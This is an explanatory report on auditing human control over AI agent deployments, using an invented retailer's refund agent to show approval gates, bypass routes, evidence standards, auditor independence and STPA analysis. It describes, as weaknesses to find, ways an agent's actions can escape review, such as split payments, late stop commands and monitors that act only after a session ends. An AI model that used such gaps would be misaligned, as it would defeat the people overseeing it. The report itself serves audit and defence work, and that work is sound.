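# Independent audits of AI agent deployments: locating and testing the points of human control

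## What the audit is and what it has to show

An independent audit of an AI agent deployment examines whether people control what the agent does. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through tools, such as a payment system or a customer database, without needing instructions for every step. Companies that let agents issue refunds, change records or move money often tell customers, insurers and regulators that there is a "human in the loop". An outside auditor treats that phrase as a factual claim about a working system and gathers evidence for or against it.

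In an invented case, an online retailer uses an agent to handle 40,000 refund requests a month. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether a refund is due and sends an instruction to the payment system. The company says a person approves every refund above $200.

The operations manager can confirm that a person approves every refund above $200, but managers describe a process as they believe it runs. A screenshot of the approval page shows only that the page exists. A log with a human click beside every refund above $200 would be better evidence, but it would not show whether the money had already gone when the reviewer clicked, whether some refunds never reached the log, whether the payment system would have blocked the refund without the click, whether the reviewer read anything first, or whether the process still works the same way after last week's software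 update.

### Agents, deployments and control points

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. The software that runs this loop, which the study calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The study also places approval checkpoints in the harness. So when a refund waits for a person's approval, ordinary software is holding it, and how reliably it does so depends on how someone configured it.

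The deployment is the configured system in use: model, prompts, tools, permissions, connected systems, and the people who run and review it. Two retailers could license the same model and have very different deployments. One might give its agent a payment credential that stops working at $200, while the other gives its agent an unlimited credential and a written instruction to ask first.

A control point is a place in the workflow where a person can approve, reject, change, stop or reverse an agent's action. The audit requires one only for consequential actions, meaning those whose effect on money, rights, safety or data is serious enough to warrant it. It doesn't require one for every action because 40,000 requests a month is about 1,300 a day, and many will be trivial. The invented retailer has in effect set the threshold at $200, but an auditor may decide on a different one.

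"Human in the loop" can refer to at least four arrangements, which differ in when the person gets to act:

- **Approval before the action.** An approval gate holds an action until a person decides on it. The refund sits in a queue and no money moves.
- **Monitoring during it.** Someone watches refunds go out and can step in. This works only if that person notices a problem and acts faster than the payment does.
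- **Review after it.** Someone checks a sample of last week's refunds. Review can recover money only before the point of no return, the moment after which an action's effect can no longer be fully undone. Past that point it can still teach the company something.
- **The power to stop the system.** Switching the agent off, or revoking its credentials, limits what happens next and does nothing about refunds already paid. The EU AI Act requires such a power for high-risk systems.

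Zhu and Cai (2026) write in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, that if an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, "the interaction is notification rather than control". They also point out that what a person can see depends on where in the process they are placed. Someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, and someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. An auditor therefore learns very little if a company reports only that a human is present.

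### Design and operating effectiveness

Financial auditors have long had terms for whether a control works, and these terms apply well to AI agents. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States, defines two of them in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing internal control over financial reporting. Design effectiveness is whether a control would work if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as described. Operating effectiveness is whether the control is operating as designed, and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence. Under the standard, auditors give an opinion as of a specified date. An agent pays refunds every day, so auditors of its deployment do better to ask whether the control worked over a stated period, and this report uses "operating effectiveness"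 in that sense from here on.

A refund gate can fail in design or in operation. If the reviewer's screen shows only a name and an amount, the design is at fault, because even a diligent reviewer could not tell a good refund from a bad one. With the full order history on the screen, the design may be sound, but the gate still fails in operation if the team approves the whole queue at once every evening in December.

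The two questions call for different evidence. The PCAOB standard ranks the auditor's methods from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. A walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin through every system to the final record, is ordinarily enough to test design. To test operation, the auditor of the refund agent might take a batch of cases that reviewers have already decided, decide them again from the same documents, and compare the results. One missed case would not make the control ineffective, since the standard accepts that an effective control can have some deviations. The auditor also needs more evidence to conclude that a control works than to conclude that it doesn't.

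Software settings mostly show how a control is designed. UiPath (2026), a vendor of automation software, introduced a policy in May that lets administrators block anyone from publishing an agent that has no defined human approval or validation point. An auditor who finds that policy switched on has good reason to believe that a checkpoint exists, but needs other tests to establish whether the person at the checkpoint reads the cases when busy.

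The accounting standard has a narrower purpose than an agent audit, since it concerns errors that could materially misstate a company's accounts. An agent could wrongly refuse refunds to several hundred customers, which matters a great deal to them, without causing a material misstatement.

### Why the whole system is the thing to audit

Human control over an agent comes from the way the parts of a system work together, like other properties that systems engineering studies. In the refund case, it depends on software that holds the payment, permissions that leave the agent no other way to pay, enough reviewers for the queue, and a procedure that lets them refuse the payment. A change to any one of these can end the control while the others look unchanged.

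Permissions show this most clearly. In its guidance, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns against "wildcard" trust grants, in which a user approves all future operations of a given type at once, because they effectively remove human oversight of those operations. If a supervisor at the invented retailer ticked "always allow refunds", no one would be approving refunds any more, even though the gate's code, the staff rota and the written policy would be unchanged.

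Zhu and Cai write the unit of analysis as

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it acts, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. For the retailer, E includes the payment system and U is the company. The customer belongs to none of the four. Zhu and Cai keep affected people outside U on purpose, because such people can suffer the consequences without having delegated anything.

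The people in the system need testing as much as the software does. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on the reliability of agents in business use, evaluates the human and the AI together under a given oversight policy. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of human and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Such a combination can still beat the agent alone, but an auditor cannot assume how much a reviewer adds. The paper also warns that compulsory oversight gives false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current ways of building and deploying agents themselves harm effective oversight. It is a position paper based on a review of earlier research on automation, so an auditor should treat it as a reason to measure the reviewers at this company, not as a finding about them.

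### What other kinds of assessment leave out

A model evaluation measures how a model behaves on a set of tests, but it doesn't include the retailer's permissions or reviewers. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* states that an assessment limited to the underlying model cannot establish whether a configured deployment is appropriately controlled. AIUC submitted the response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC sells certification and insurance for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in assessments of deployments, but the argument holds regardless.

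A management-system certificate, such as one under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, concerns an organisation's policies, division of responsibilities and review cycle for managing AI. A company could handle all of these conscientiously and still have an agent with a payment credential that has no spending limit.

A self-assessment may have the best access, but the assessor has a stake in the result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe how pressure to release leads safety teams at companies that develop advanced models to narrow the scope of a review or sign off early. An outside auditor removes that conflict of interest but still depends on the company in some ways. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that the system under audit usually generates the evidence, in the form of logs that the agent, its provider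 or its host could alter.

Brundage and colleagues also define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or the organisation behind it. They define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party that provides assurance that a claim is accurate, that an organisation meets a standard, or both. The refund audit needs verification to confirm whether a person decides on every refund above $200, and evaluation to assess how good those decisions are.

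Their proposal does not cover companies that only deploy other people's models, such as the retailer. They add that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. For human control, this dependence varies with what is being tested. If the payment system refuses every refund above $200 that lacks a recorded approval, it does so whatever the model produces. The reviewers' accuracy depends more on the model, because the agent may well write the summary they read.

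### The 2021 proposal

The idea of auditing automated systems in this way predates current AI agents. In 2021 Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, proposed independent audits for "highly automated systems", meaning systems that analyse data, reach a decision by algorithm and then act on it automatically. The group included engineers, lawyers, NASA researchers and a representative of the reinsurer Swiss Re. They thought the many published sets of AI principles were worthy but of little practical help to anyone designing or running a system.

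Their model was financial accounting. When the United States adopted Generally Accepted Accounting Principles in 1973, the securities regulator made them compulsory for listed companies within 18 months, and independent auditors have checked accounts against them since. Falco and colleagues wanted a comparable set of rules for automated systems, each with a yes-or-no answer, and organised them under three headings:

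1. **Assessment.** Before a system goes into use, its developers and operators identify what could go wrong, how likely and how severe it would be, and how they will reduce the risk. The level of human oversight is one of the things they settle at this stage.
2. **Audit trail.** The system records what it did and in what circumstances, as an aircraft's flight recorder does, so that investigators can reconstruct failures and near misses.
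3. **Adherence.** The system follows the rules of the places and industries in which it operates.

They expected insurers, courts and government agencies to make such audits stick.

The execution record used in agent auditing descends directly from the audit trail. It logs inputs, tool calls, permissions used, human decisions and resulting effects. AIUC prefers such records to the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match the steps it took. The proposal was a plan, however, and stated that it would need testing and refinement on working systems. It also gives little help with assessing human reviewers. A yes-or-no rule can settle whether an approval gate exists, but measuring how often reviewers catch bad refunds gives a rate, and somebody has to decide what rate is good enough.

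### Five claims an auditor must support

Five things must be true for "a person approves every refund above $200" to mean what an insurer or a customer would assume it means. The list combines ideas from the 2021 proposal, financial auditing and recent work on agents, but doesn't appear in this form in any of them.

1. **Each consequential action has a control point before its point of no return.** The reviewer decides while the retailer can still withhold the money or recover all of it.
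2. **No route avoids the control point.** A bypass route is any path by which a consequential action can take effect without passing its control point. If the agent can pay a $300 refund as two payments of $150, it has one.
3. **The decision governs the action.** When the reviewer rejects a refund, the system does not pay it. When the reviewer approves one, the system pays that amount to that customer, once.
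4. **The reviewer can catch errors, and does.** "Can" covers information, time, knowledge and the authority to refuse. "Does" calls for a measured catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that reviewers stop or correct.
5. **All of this stays true after changes.** The retailer may switch to a new model, connect another tool, raise the threshold or cut the review team. AIUC lists changes of each of these kinds among those that should prompt reassessment, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

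Any one of these five claims can fail while the other four hold. For example, a review step protects very little if the agent can bypass it or if the reviewer approves everything. The claims also need different kinds of evidence. An auditor can largely settle the first three by tracing and testing the mechanism. The fourth requires a sample of decisions, so the result has a margin of error. The fifth is partly about the future, so an auditor can only state the conditions under which the conclusion holds and check that the company would notice if they lapsed.

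None of the published standards and frameworks examined covers all five claims for an agent deployment. The PCAOB standard comes closest in method, but it concerns financial reporting. Its auditors look for where errors could arise, test controls against the risk that managers override them, ask whether the person performing a control is competent, and consider new evidence when controls change after testing. AIUC-1, a standard written for AI agents, requires outside testing of tool calls at least every three months, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, but in AIUC's own refund example human approval is only a supplemental control. *Frontier AI Auditing* is strong on the fifth claim but addresses companies that build models. An auditor who takes on the retailer's claim therefore has to write down the criteria before testing starts, including the catch rate needed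 to pass.

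## Setting the boundary, the access and the auditor's independence

Before testing any of the five claims, the auditor and the company must agree in writing on which system the claims cover, what the auditor may examine, and who can influence the result. A company that decides these things alone can get a clean report on a badly controlled system. For instance, the invented retailer could ask for an audit of "the refund approval page", which might work perfectly while the agent pays out large sums as store credit through another tool.

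### What goes inside the boundary

AIUC, which sells certification and insurance for agents, included a usable list for setting the audit boundary in its July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board. AIUC meant the list for financial institutions, but a retailer could use it with little change.

| Part of the deployment | In the invented refund case |
|---|---|
| Models and model versions | The exact version that reads messages and decides on refunds |
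| Prompts, policies and guardrails | The instructions on when a refund is due and when to ask a person |
| Retrieval sources, memory and stored state | The returns policy the agent looks up, and anything it remembers about a customer |
| Tools, code execution, outside communications and connected systems | Order lookup, payment, email, store credit |
| Identities, credentials, permissions and delegated authority | The payment credential, its spending limit, and everyone who can use it |
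| Sub-agents and the software that coordinates them | A fraud-checking agent that can also send payment instructions |
| Human approval and escalation points | The review queue, and the supervisor who gets the hard cases |
| Limits on money, time, rate and volume | The $200 threshold and any daily cap per customer |
| Monitoring, incident response and recovery | Alerts for unusual refund volumes, and the procedure for switching the agent off |
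| Production environment and third parties | The live payment processor, the cloud host, the model provider, any outsourced reviewers |

To fill in such a table, the auditor starts from the effects that matter, such as money leaving the company, and traces back to everything that can cause them. Starting from the company's own diagram is riskier because it may leave out parts people forgot. The company may still want to exclude something, perhaps because a supplier won't cooperate. The auditor can accept that if the report names the exclusion and narrows the claim to match. For example, "A person approves every card refund above $200" is narrower than the claim the retailer makes to its customers.

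AIUC also defines an "operating envelope", the set of tasks, data, tools, limits and approval requirements within which a company has authorised an agent to work. The audit boundary must be wider, because it must cover everything the agent is able to do. If a retailer's agent holds a payment credential with no limit, the boundary includes refunds of any size, even those the retailer hasn't authorised.

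Every entry needs a version and a date. A claim about three months of refunds covers every configuration that ran in those months, and a model provider may change the version without changing the product name. If the retailer cannot tell which version ran in the second month, the auditor has to state that in the report.

Suppliers are often the hardest part, since the retailer cannot give the auditor access to a model provider's systems. AIUC advises documenting the missing information and any of the company's own controls that compensate for it. A certificate from the provider can go in the file, but it is not evidence of how the retailer configured the agent. The auditor can often test the payment processor without inside access by sending a test refund with no approval attached and checking whether the processor pays it.

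### Why a test of the model is not enough

Suppose the auditor tested only whether the model follows its instruction to ask before paying a refund of more than $200, and the model asked in all 1,000 invented trials. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, assuming the trials resemble real requests. Even a model that always asks is little help if the surrounding software pays the refund after ten minutes without an answer.

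Evaluators of the most advanced models have run into the same limit. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. One example is whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. The nonprofit evaluator METR acted on a similar view when it examined the risks from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

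Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, separate audits of the model, of the technical systems around it, and of the company's governance. They judge that assurance about a model goes out of date fastest and needs the scarcest specialists, while logging, access control and monitoring change more slowly and can largely be tested by people trained in ordinary IT auditing. These are reasoned estimates for companies that build models, made without field data. If they also hold for deployers, a normal audit team should be able to do the refund audit, since most of it concerns permissions, queues and logs.

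### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. A lack of any one can compromise an audit that looks independent in the other two respects.

Technical independence means that the people checking the system had no part in building it and that they form their own understanding of it. An audit firm that configured the retailer's approval gate would breach this, because its staff would be checking their own work. An auditor who only reran the agent vendor's test suite would also breach it, because the audit would miss the same problems the vendor's tests miss.

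Managerial independence means that the auditor chooses what to examine, how and when, and can report findings without anyone's prior approval. The retailer's head of operations would breach it by choosing which weeks the auditor may sample and leaving out December.

Financial independence means that the people under audit cannot control the audit budget. An auditor lacks it if the head of operations can cut off funding after a bad interim finding. A fee that depends on a favourable result is a more obvious breach.

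The standard defines independence mainly as independence from the organisation that develops the system. For an agent in daily use, the auditor also needs to be independent of the people who run it, including the manager of the review team. AIUC asks for the same separation.

Personal ties fall outside all three kinds. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR disclosed, and that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will. The essay is polemical, but both objections suggest terms for an ordinary audit contract. The auditor should declare close relationships with the client's staff, and the report should record any decision by the client to end the work early.

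### Who hires the auditor

Internal auditors are employees who review the company's own controls and report to its board, and they can repeat their checks every month. Gomez and colleagues note that keeping the work in-house also limits the exposure of sensitive information, but makes the audit somewhat less independent. They describe a mixed arrangement in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. This would suit a retailer whose auditors know the payment system well but have never tested an agent. An insurer might still see the result as a form of self-assessment and give it less weight.

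AIUC recommends considering an outside assessor where internal staff lack independence or skill, where the system has substantial autonomy or authority, or where it affects customers or critical operations. A refund agent could meet the last two conditions as soon as it is deployed. However, the company usually pays the outside firm and can replace it the next year, which puts the firm under pressure to please the company. Having the board hire the firm and fixing the fee and term in advance both reduce that pressure. US law already requires the board's audit committee, rather than the managers whose figures are being audited, to appoint a listed company's financial auditors.

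Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture shows how an evaluator can have several financial ties to the company it evaluates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation of its models directly, and that Accenture is already the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither yet exists. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out criteria under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that the fees alone may not make it dependent, but any audit report would still need to disclose that it is Anthropic's customer and supplier as well as its evaluator.

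An insurer or regulator could choose the assessor instead, so the assessor's next job would not depend on pleasing the company. A regulator may also have legal power to demand records. An insurer has its own money at stake if the controls fail, but it cares mainly about losses it covers. It might not care about wrongly refused refunds, which hurt customers but save the retailer money.

The best evidence on this choice comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state regulator to change this at a random group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and checked their work by measuring some of the same emissions again. These auditors were far less likely to falsely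 report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less. Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It does give a reason to prefer an assessor whom the retailer neither picks nor pays, or at least to have someone else repeat part of the auditor's work.

### The access each claim needs

Even an independent auditor will miss things if they see only what the company prepares. Each of the five claims requires different access, and without that access the audit has a specific gap.

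| Claim | Access needed | Unverified without it |
|---|---|---|
| The control point comes before the point of no return | Workflow configuration, payment settings, timestamps from both systems | Whether money moves before the reviewer decides |
| No route avoids the control point | Full permission tables, every credential that can pay, raw payment logs | Whether refunds leave by other routes |
| The decision governs the action | A test copy of the deployment, or permission for a few controlled live transactions | Whether a rejection stops the payment |
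| Reviewers can and do catch errors | Reviewers' time, past cases as they appeared on screen, permission to insert test cases | The catch rate |
| All of this survives changes | Change history, release procedures, notices from suppliers | Whether the findings still apply |

The logs should cover every refund in the period, because a sample the company selects could leave out the cases that matter. They should come from the payment processor where possible, so that the auditor can compare the refunds above $200 that the processor paid with the approvals in the retailer's records and investigate any refund without a match.

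A test copy lets the auditor attempt forbidden refunds without moving real money, but the result applies to the live system only if the two match. Teams often give test systems looser permissions and a simulated payment service. The auditor therefore compares the two configurations line by line and repeats the most important test in production with a small, reversible transaction.

Reviewers know things that no log contains, such as which warnings everyone ignores and what happens when the queue gets long. The auditor should interview them without their manager in the room. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR more generally that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

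Deep access also creates risks. Raw refund logs hold customers' names and purchases, and a full list of permissions would be useful to a thief. Gomez and colleagues suggest tiered access, a secure room for the most sensitive material, and time limits. The retailer could grant read-only access on its own premises for the length of the audit, which protects the data while still letting the auditor see it.

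### Ranking the evidence

Access determines how strong the evidence can be. Take the claim that the system never pays a refund after a reviewer has rejected it. From weakest to strongest, the auditor might have:

1. A statement from the operations manager that rejected refunds never go out.
2. A written procedure or design document containing that rule.
3. A screenshot of the setting switched on, which covers one moment and one screen of the company's choosing.
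4. The live settings, which the auditor exports or watches an administrator open.
5. Complete payment logs from the processor, with no payment against any rejected refund.
6. The auditor's own test, in which someone rejects a set of refunds and the auditor checks whether any money moves.

The last two can be swapped, because a test shows how the mechanism works on the day of the test, but only logs can show whether it worked before then.

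A document written before the audit, such as an old incident report, is usually better evidence than an answer written for the auditor, because its author had no audit in mind. For its review of a 2025 Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents as well as written answers to its questions and spoken answers in interviews with key employees.

A signed statement from management is the same kind of evidence as an unsigned one. If the retailer's finance director formally attests that no refund bypasses review, the director becomes accountable for that claim, but it remains a statement from management until the auditor has checked the payments.

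### When the company refuses

If the company refuses access, the auditor should mark the affected claim "unverified" and record what the auditor asked for, who declined, what reason they gave and which conclusions the refusal affects. "No exceptions found" would mislead readers, who would assume the auditor had looked. The report should not treat the refusal as proof that the control fails, since the company may have a legitimate reason, such as a privacy law.

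Suppose the invented retailer gives the auditor access to its review queue but withholds the payment processor's logs and the list of credentials. The auditor can confirm that refunds in the queue wait for a decision, but can't tell whether other refunds bypass it. The main claim, that a person approves *every* refund above $200, is therefore unverified, however well the queue performed.

### What AI developers have agreed to

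In late 2026 two leading AI developers published terms for outside assessors working inside their offices. These assessors study the development and internal use of advanced models rather than checking refunds, but the terms show what companies concede and where they keep control.

Anthropic began in October with six people from METR, who received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the first weeks, the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the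 evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up its competitors. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell how much they must take on trust.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. The nonprofit Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to what Altman had promised. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests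 and which ones OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace.

OpenAI's rights over publication vary by assessor:

- Transluce must show OpenAI its report in advance, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
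- Apollo Research accepted similar redactions, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable", in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that.
- OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, under the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, had reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before reports came out.

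Critics focused on access to people. Von Arx told NPR that no assessor could see OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. An outsider could not rely on such work as an audit, though it may well make models safer.

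### Which terms suit an ordinary deployer

The retailer could adopt the duty to publish refused requests with almost no effort, along with Apollo's rule that a company cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Both should be in the contract before work starts. The auditor should also be able to take disputes over access to the board, as Transluce can, because the operations manager who refuses to hand over a log may be the person whose work it would expose.

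Broad redaction rights are much harder to justify for a retailer than for Anthropic, which can argue that details of its research would help rival developers. The retailer's secrets are mostly customer data and fraud rules, which the auditor can usually remove without hiding whether the gate works. If a public report needs cuts, the insurer or regulator relying on it can receive the full version in confidence.

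A short delay in publication is reasonable when the findings would show thieves how to get an unapproved refund. The contract should set a fixed limit on the delay, and the final report should describe both the flaw the auditor found and the repair. Otherwise, a gate that failed for most of the year could appear in the report as one that works.

The retailer needs cooperation from its own suppliers, which the developers' agreements don't provide, but it doesn't need six resident evaluators or prior approval of every conversation with staff. Its supply contracts must already include rights to audit suppliers and to receive notice of changes, because a payment processor or model provider has little reason to grant those rights once an audit is under way.

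## Finding every point where a person can stop or change an action

Once the boundary and access are settled, the auditor maps how the agent's actions take effect and where a person can step in. This map provides most of the evidence on two of the five claims: that each consequential action has a control point early enough to stop or change it, and that no route bypasses that point. The later tests also depend on the map, because the auditor can't test a route they don't know about.

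### Tracing back from the effects

Most companies can supply a diagram of their process. The invented retailer's diagram follows a refund from the customer's message to the agent, then to the approval screen if the amount is above $200, and finally to the payment system. It describes ordinary refunds accurately, but whoever drew it traced a typical refund, so it omits anything that such a refund doesn't involve, such as a program that resends failed payments at night.

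The auditor therefore works backwards from the effects, as in setting the boundary, but in more detail:

1. List the effects that could do serious harm. For the retailer these include card refunds, store credit, changes to customer records, leaks of personal data, and refusals of refunds that the company owes.
2. Trace each effect back to every tool, credential and scheduled job that can cause it. For card refunds, the auditor gets the payment processor's list of credentials that can issue one, finds every program and person using each credential, and then finds out what sets each program off.
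3. Mark the point of no return on each route.
4. Mark every place before that point where a person can approve, reject, change or stop the action, and write down who that person is.
5. Look for bypass routes. A route with nobody marked on it before the point of no return is one, and so is any shortcut around a person who is marked.

Tracing back from the payment works because there are only a few ways to pay a refund, compared with many ways to start one. The retailer may not know how many programs can start a refund, but its payment processor can list every credential that can pay one, and some person or program must be using each credential.

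In a 2024 article published by USENIX, an association for computer systems professionals, Google's reliability engineers wrote that their diagrams of how data moves between systems were "almost always either incomplete or out of date". One diagram had more than 100 parts, and they saw no obvious place to start looking for flaws. An auditor can start from a short list of harmful effects instead.

The method finds only routes to effects on the list, so it may miss harms to customers if managers write the list alone. If four programs share a credential, the processor's records may also not distinguish between them, in which case the auditor has to search the retailer's code and server logs for each program that uses it.

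The point of no return also differs between effects. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) defines reversibility as whether someone can correct an error before serious harm occurs, which is stricter than whether the software has an undo button. Suppose the invented retailer's processor sends card refunds to the card networks at 4 a.m. each day. The retailer can cancel a refund until then, but afterwards has to ask the customer for the money back. Store credit reaches the point of no return when the customer spends it, perhaps within a minute, and an email containing someone else's address reaches it as soon as it is sent.

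An auditor can judge whether a person is able to intervene by using four conditions for control that the USENIX article takes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, an understanding of how it works, and a way to observe its state. A finance manager who reads yesterday's refund totals each morning can observe the refunds but is too late to stop them. An engineer may be able to switch the agent off but won't know when to do so if no alert ever arrives.

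### The control structure and unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more disciplined way to do the same work. Engineers use it in aviation and other fields where accidents often happen even though every part worked as designed. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas explain it in their 2018 *STPA Handbook*.

The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss if conditions are bad enough. For the retailer, one hazard is that a refund above $200 is being sent and no person has decided on it. This wording covers every cause, including those nobody has thought of yet.

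The auditor next draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. A controller is a person or program that makes decisions to achieve a goal. Control actions are the commands it can give, and feedback is the information it gets back. In the refund case, the reviewer controls the agent's large refunds by approving or rejecting them, using the order history and the agent's summary as feedback. The agent controls the payment system by sending it instructions, and the review manager controls the reviewer through procedures and targets.

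Drawing this diagram can expose problems before any testing. Someone may have to make decisions without the necessary information, or may receive warnings without the power to act on them. Two controllers may be able to send conflicting commands to the same system. An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel exists, not that commands sent through it will be carried out.

The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe. The four possible ways apply to an approval gate as follows.

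| How a control action can be unsafe | At the approval gate in the invented refund case |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A $450 refund goes out and no reviewer ever sees it |
| Someone gives it when they should not | The reviewer approves $450 for goods the customer never returned, or approves a valid refund for the wrong amount |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The reviewer rejects a refund at 9 a.m. that the processor sent at 4 a.m. |
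| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A supervisor pauses all refunds during a fraud attack, but the pause expires while the attack continues |

The last row applies only to commands with a duration, such as a pause or a standing permission that someone granted and then forgot. It does not apply to a single click on "approve". Slides from the STAMP Workshop (2026) give a software example in which an engineer stops a rollback halfway, leaving part of a live service on the faulty version.

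According to the *STPA Handbook*, these four categories are provably complete. The analyst can still miss cases within a category, so each entry must state its context. For example, "the reviewer approves a refund" describes an unsafe action only with added context, such as "for goods the customer never returned". In STPA, an entry stays on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might fail.

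Finally, the analyst works backwards to causes. The controller may have had bad information or a bad procedure. A command may have had no effect, as when a reviewer clicks "reject" and the message never arrives. Or the effect may have occurred although nobody sent the command, which is the most useful cause for finding bypass routes. In the handbook's example, a hydraulic valve fails and an aircraft's brakes come on by themselves. For the retailer, the equivalent is a refund that goes out with no approval, so the auditor asks what besides an approval can make the payment system issue a refund.

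A good control can be useless if nobody is told when to use it. In 2021 an automatic system at Google received a wrong figure for how much computing capacity an important service was using, and calculated that the service needed far less. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could object, but it sent no notice that a cut was pending. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage. On a map of control points, the delay would have looked like ample time to intervene. The auditor should therefore record how each person learns that a decision is waiting.

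### What STPA has found in AI systems

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, applied STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a clashing meeting and tells colleagues why. Each tool worked correctly, but using them in sequence leaked the user's private health information. The researchers derived rules from such losses for software outside the agent to enforce at every tool call. The rules block some actions, require others, allow some without asking, and send ambiguous or high-stakes ones to a person.

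They then checked the rules in a formal model, a mathematical description that software can search for violations. The search quickly found leaks without the rules, but found none with them in any sequence up to a set length. This is encouraging, but the model described a small system that they had not yet built. It also covered only the tools they had listed, so an unlisted tool would be a way around the rules.

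*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents. One unsafe control action was a stop command that arrives too late to prevent harm by the agent because the warning or the internal decision took too long. Another problem was that monitors review an agent's session after it ends, so a warning may come after a colleague has accepted the code.

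They also found four control actions with no named owner, including the authority to pause or restrict the system. The documents named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could cut it back. Carlucci and colleagues accept that real companies may have such people, and an auditor with inside access can ask. At the retailer, the auditor would ask who can raise the $200 threshold and who can lower it.

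The third case is an AI-assisted tool for writing safety analyses. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used STPA to examine the tool, which they had built themselves. The hazards they identified included unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed with known errors. The tool now blocks PDFs and emails until the errors are gone or an engineer writes a justification, which the tool saves. It still produces the faulty analysis in other file formats so that the engineer can repair it. That is sensible, but an auditor tracing back from "a faulty report reaches a client" would also ask who can forward those files.

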